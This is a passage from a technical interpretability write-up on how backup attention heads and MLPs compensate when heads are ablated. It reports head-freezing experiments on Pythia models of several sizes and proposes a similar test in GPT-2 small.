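Unlike the other three rules, a limit on unrelated damage ends the search when the model is too disrupted for the measurements to be trustworthy, whether or not backups remain. Removing the eleven heads stays well within any reasonable limit, since it disturbs unrelated text less than removing the name movers and eight random heads does. But a real backup may have other functions, in which case removing it would harm unrelated text and might end the search just as it found that backup.

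### Freezing the remaining heads together

Most of these rules work poorly when backup heads compensate for each other or when MLPs compensate. Freezing many heads at once can help in both cases. If two heads each take over when the other is missing, freezing both prevents either from responding. Any remaining compensation must then come from components that aren't frozen.

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on six Pythia models. They removed retrieval heads that had contributed about 0.8 to the margin. They then froze two copy-suppression heads and the backup heads that, on a separate set of sentences, had supplied 90% of the positive response from attention.

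| Model | Backup heads frozen | Contribution removed | Drop with nothing frozen | Drop with both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative drop means that the margin rose. If the frozen heads had supplied all the compensation and nothing else reacted, the last column would equal the contribution removed. The two values are close in the 410M and 1B models, so the researchers had found nearly all the compensating heads. In the 1.4B model, freezing also reduced the contribution removed to 0.71, but the margin fell by only 0.46. Something outside the frozen groups was making up about a third of the loss, so the search for backups in that model should continue.

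In the 2.8B model, the margin fell by twice the contribution removed. Other components must have been adding to the damage, and the frozen heads had been limiting it. Helpful and harmful reactions like these could also cancel out, so a match between the two columns doesn't prove that the search is complete. Freezing would also miss heads like 9.0 and 9.7, whose importance might grow without any change in their output.

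The same approach could show whether a second round is worthwhile in GPT-2 small. A researcher would remove the three name movers and record the outputs of the 17 undocumented heads in layers 10 and 11, then remove the eight backups as well while holding those 17 heads at their recorded outputs. A margin near 0.61 would mean that the 17 heads had supplied the second wave of compensation, and the loop should run again to identify which ones. A margin near 1.27 would suggest that MLPs or LayerNorm had supplied it instead, and a search for heads that take over by changing their output could stop after one tier.
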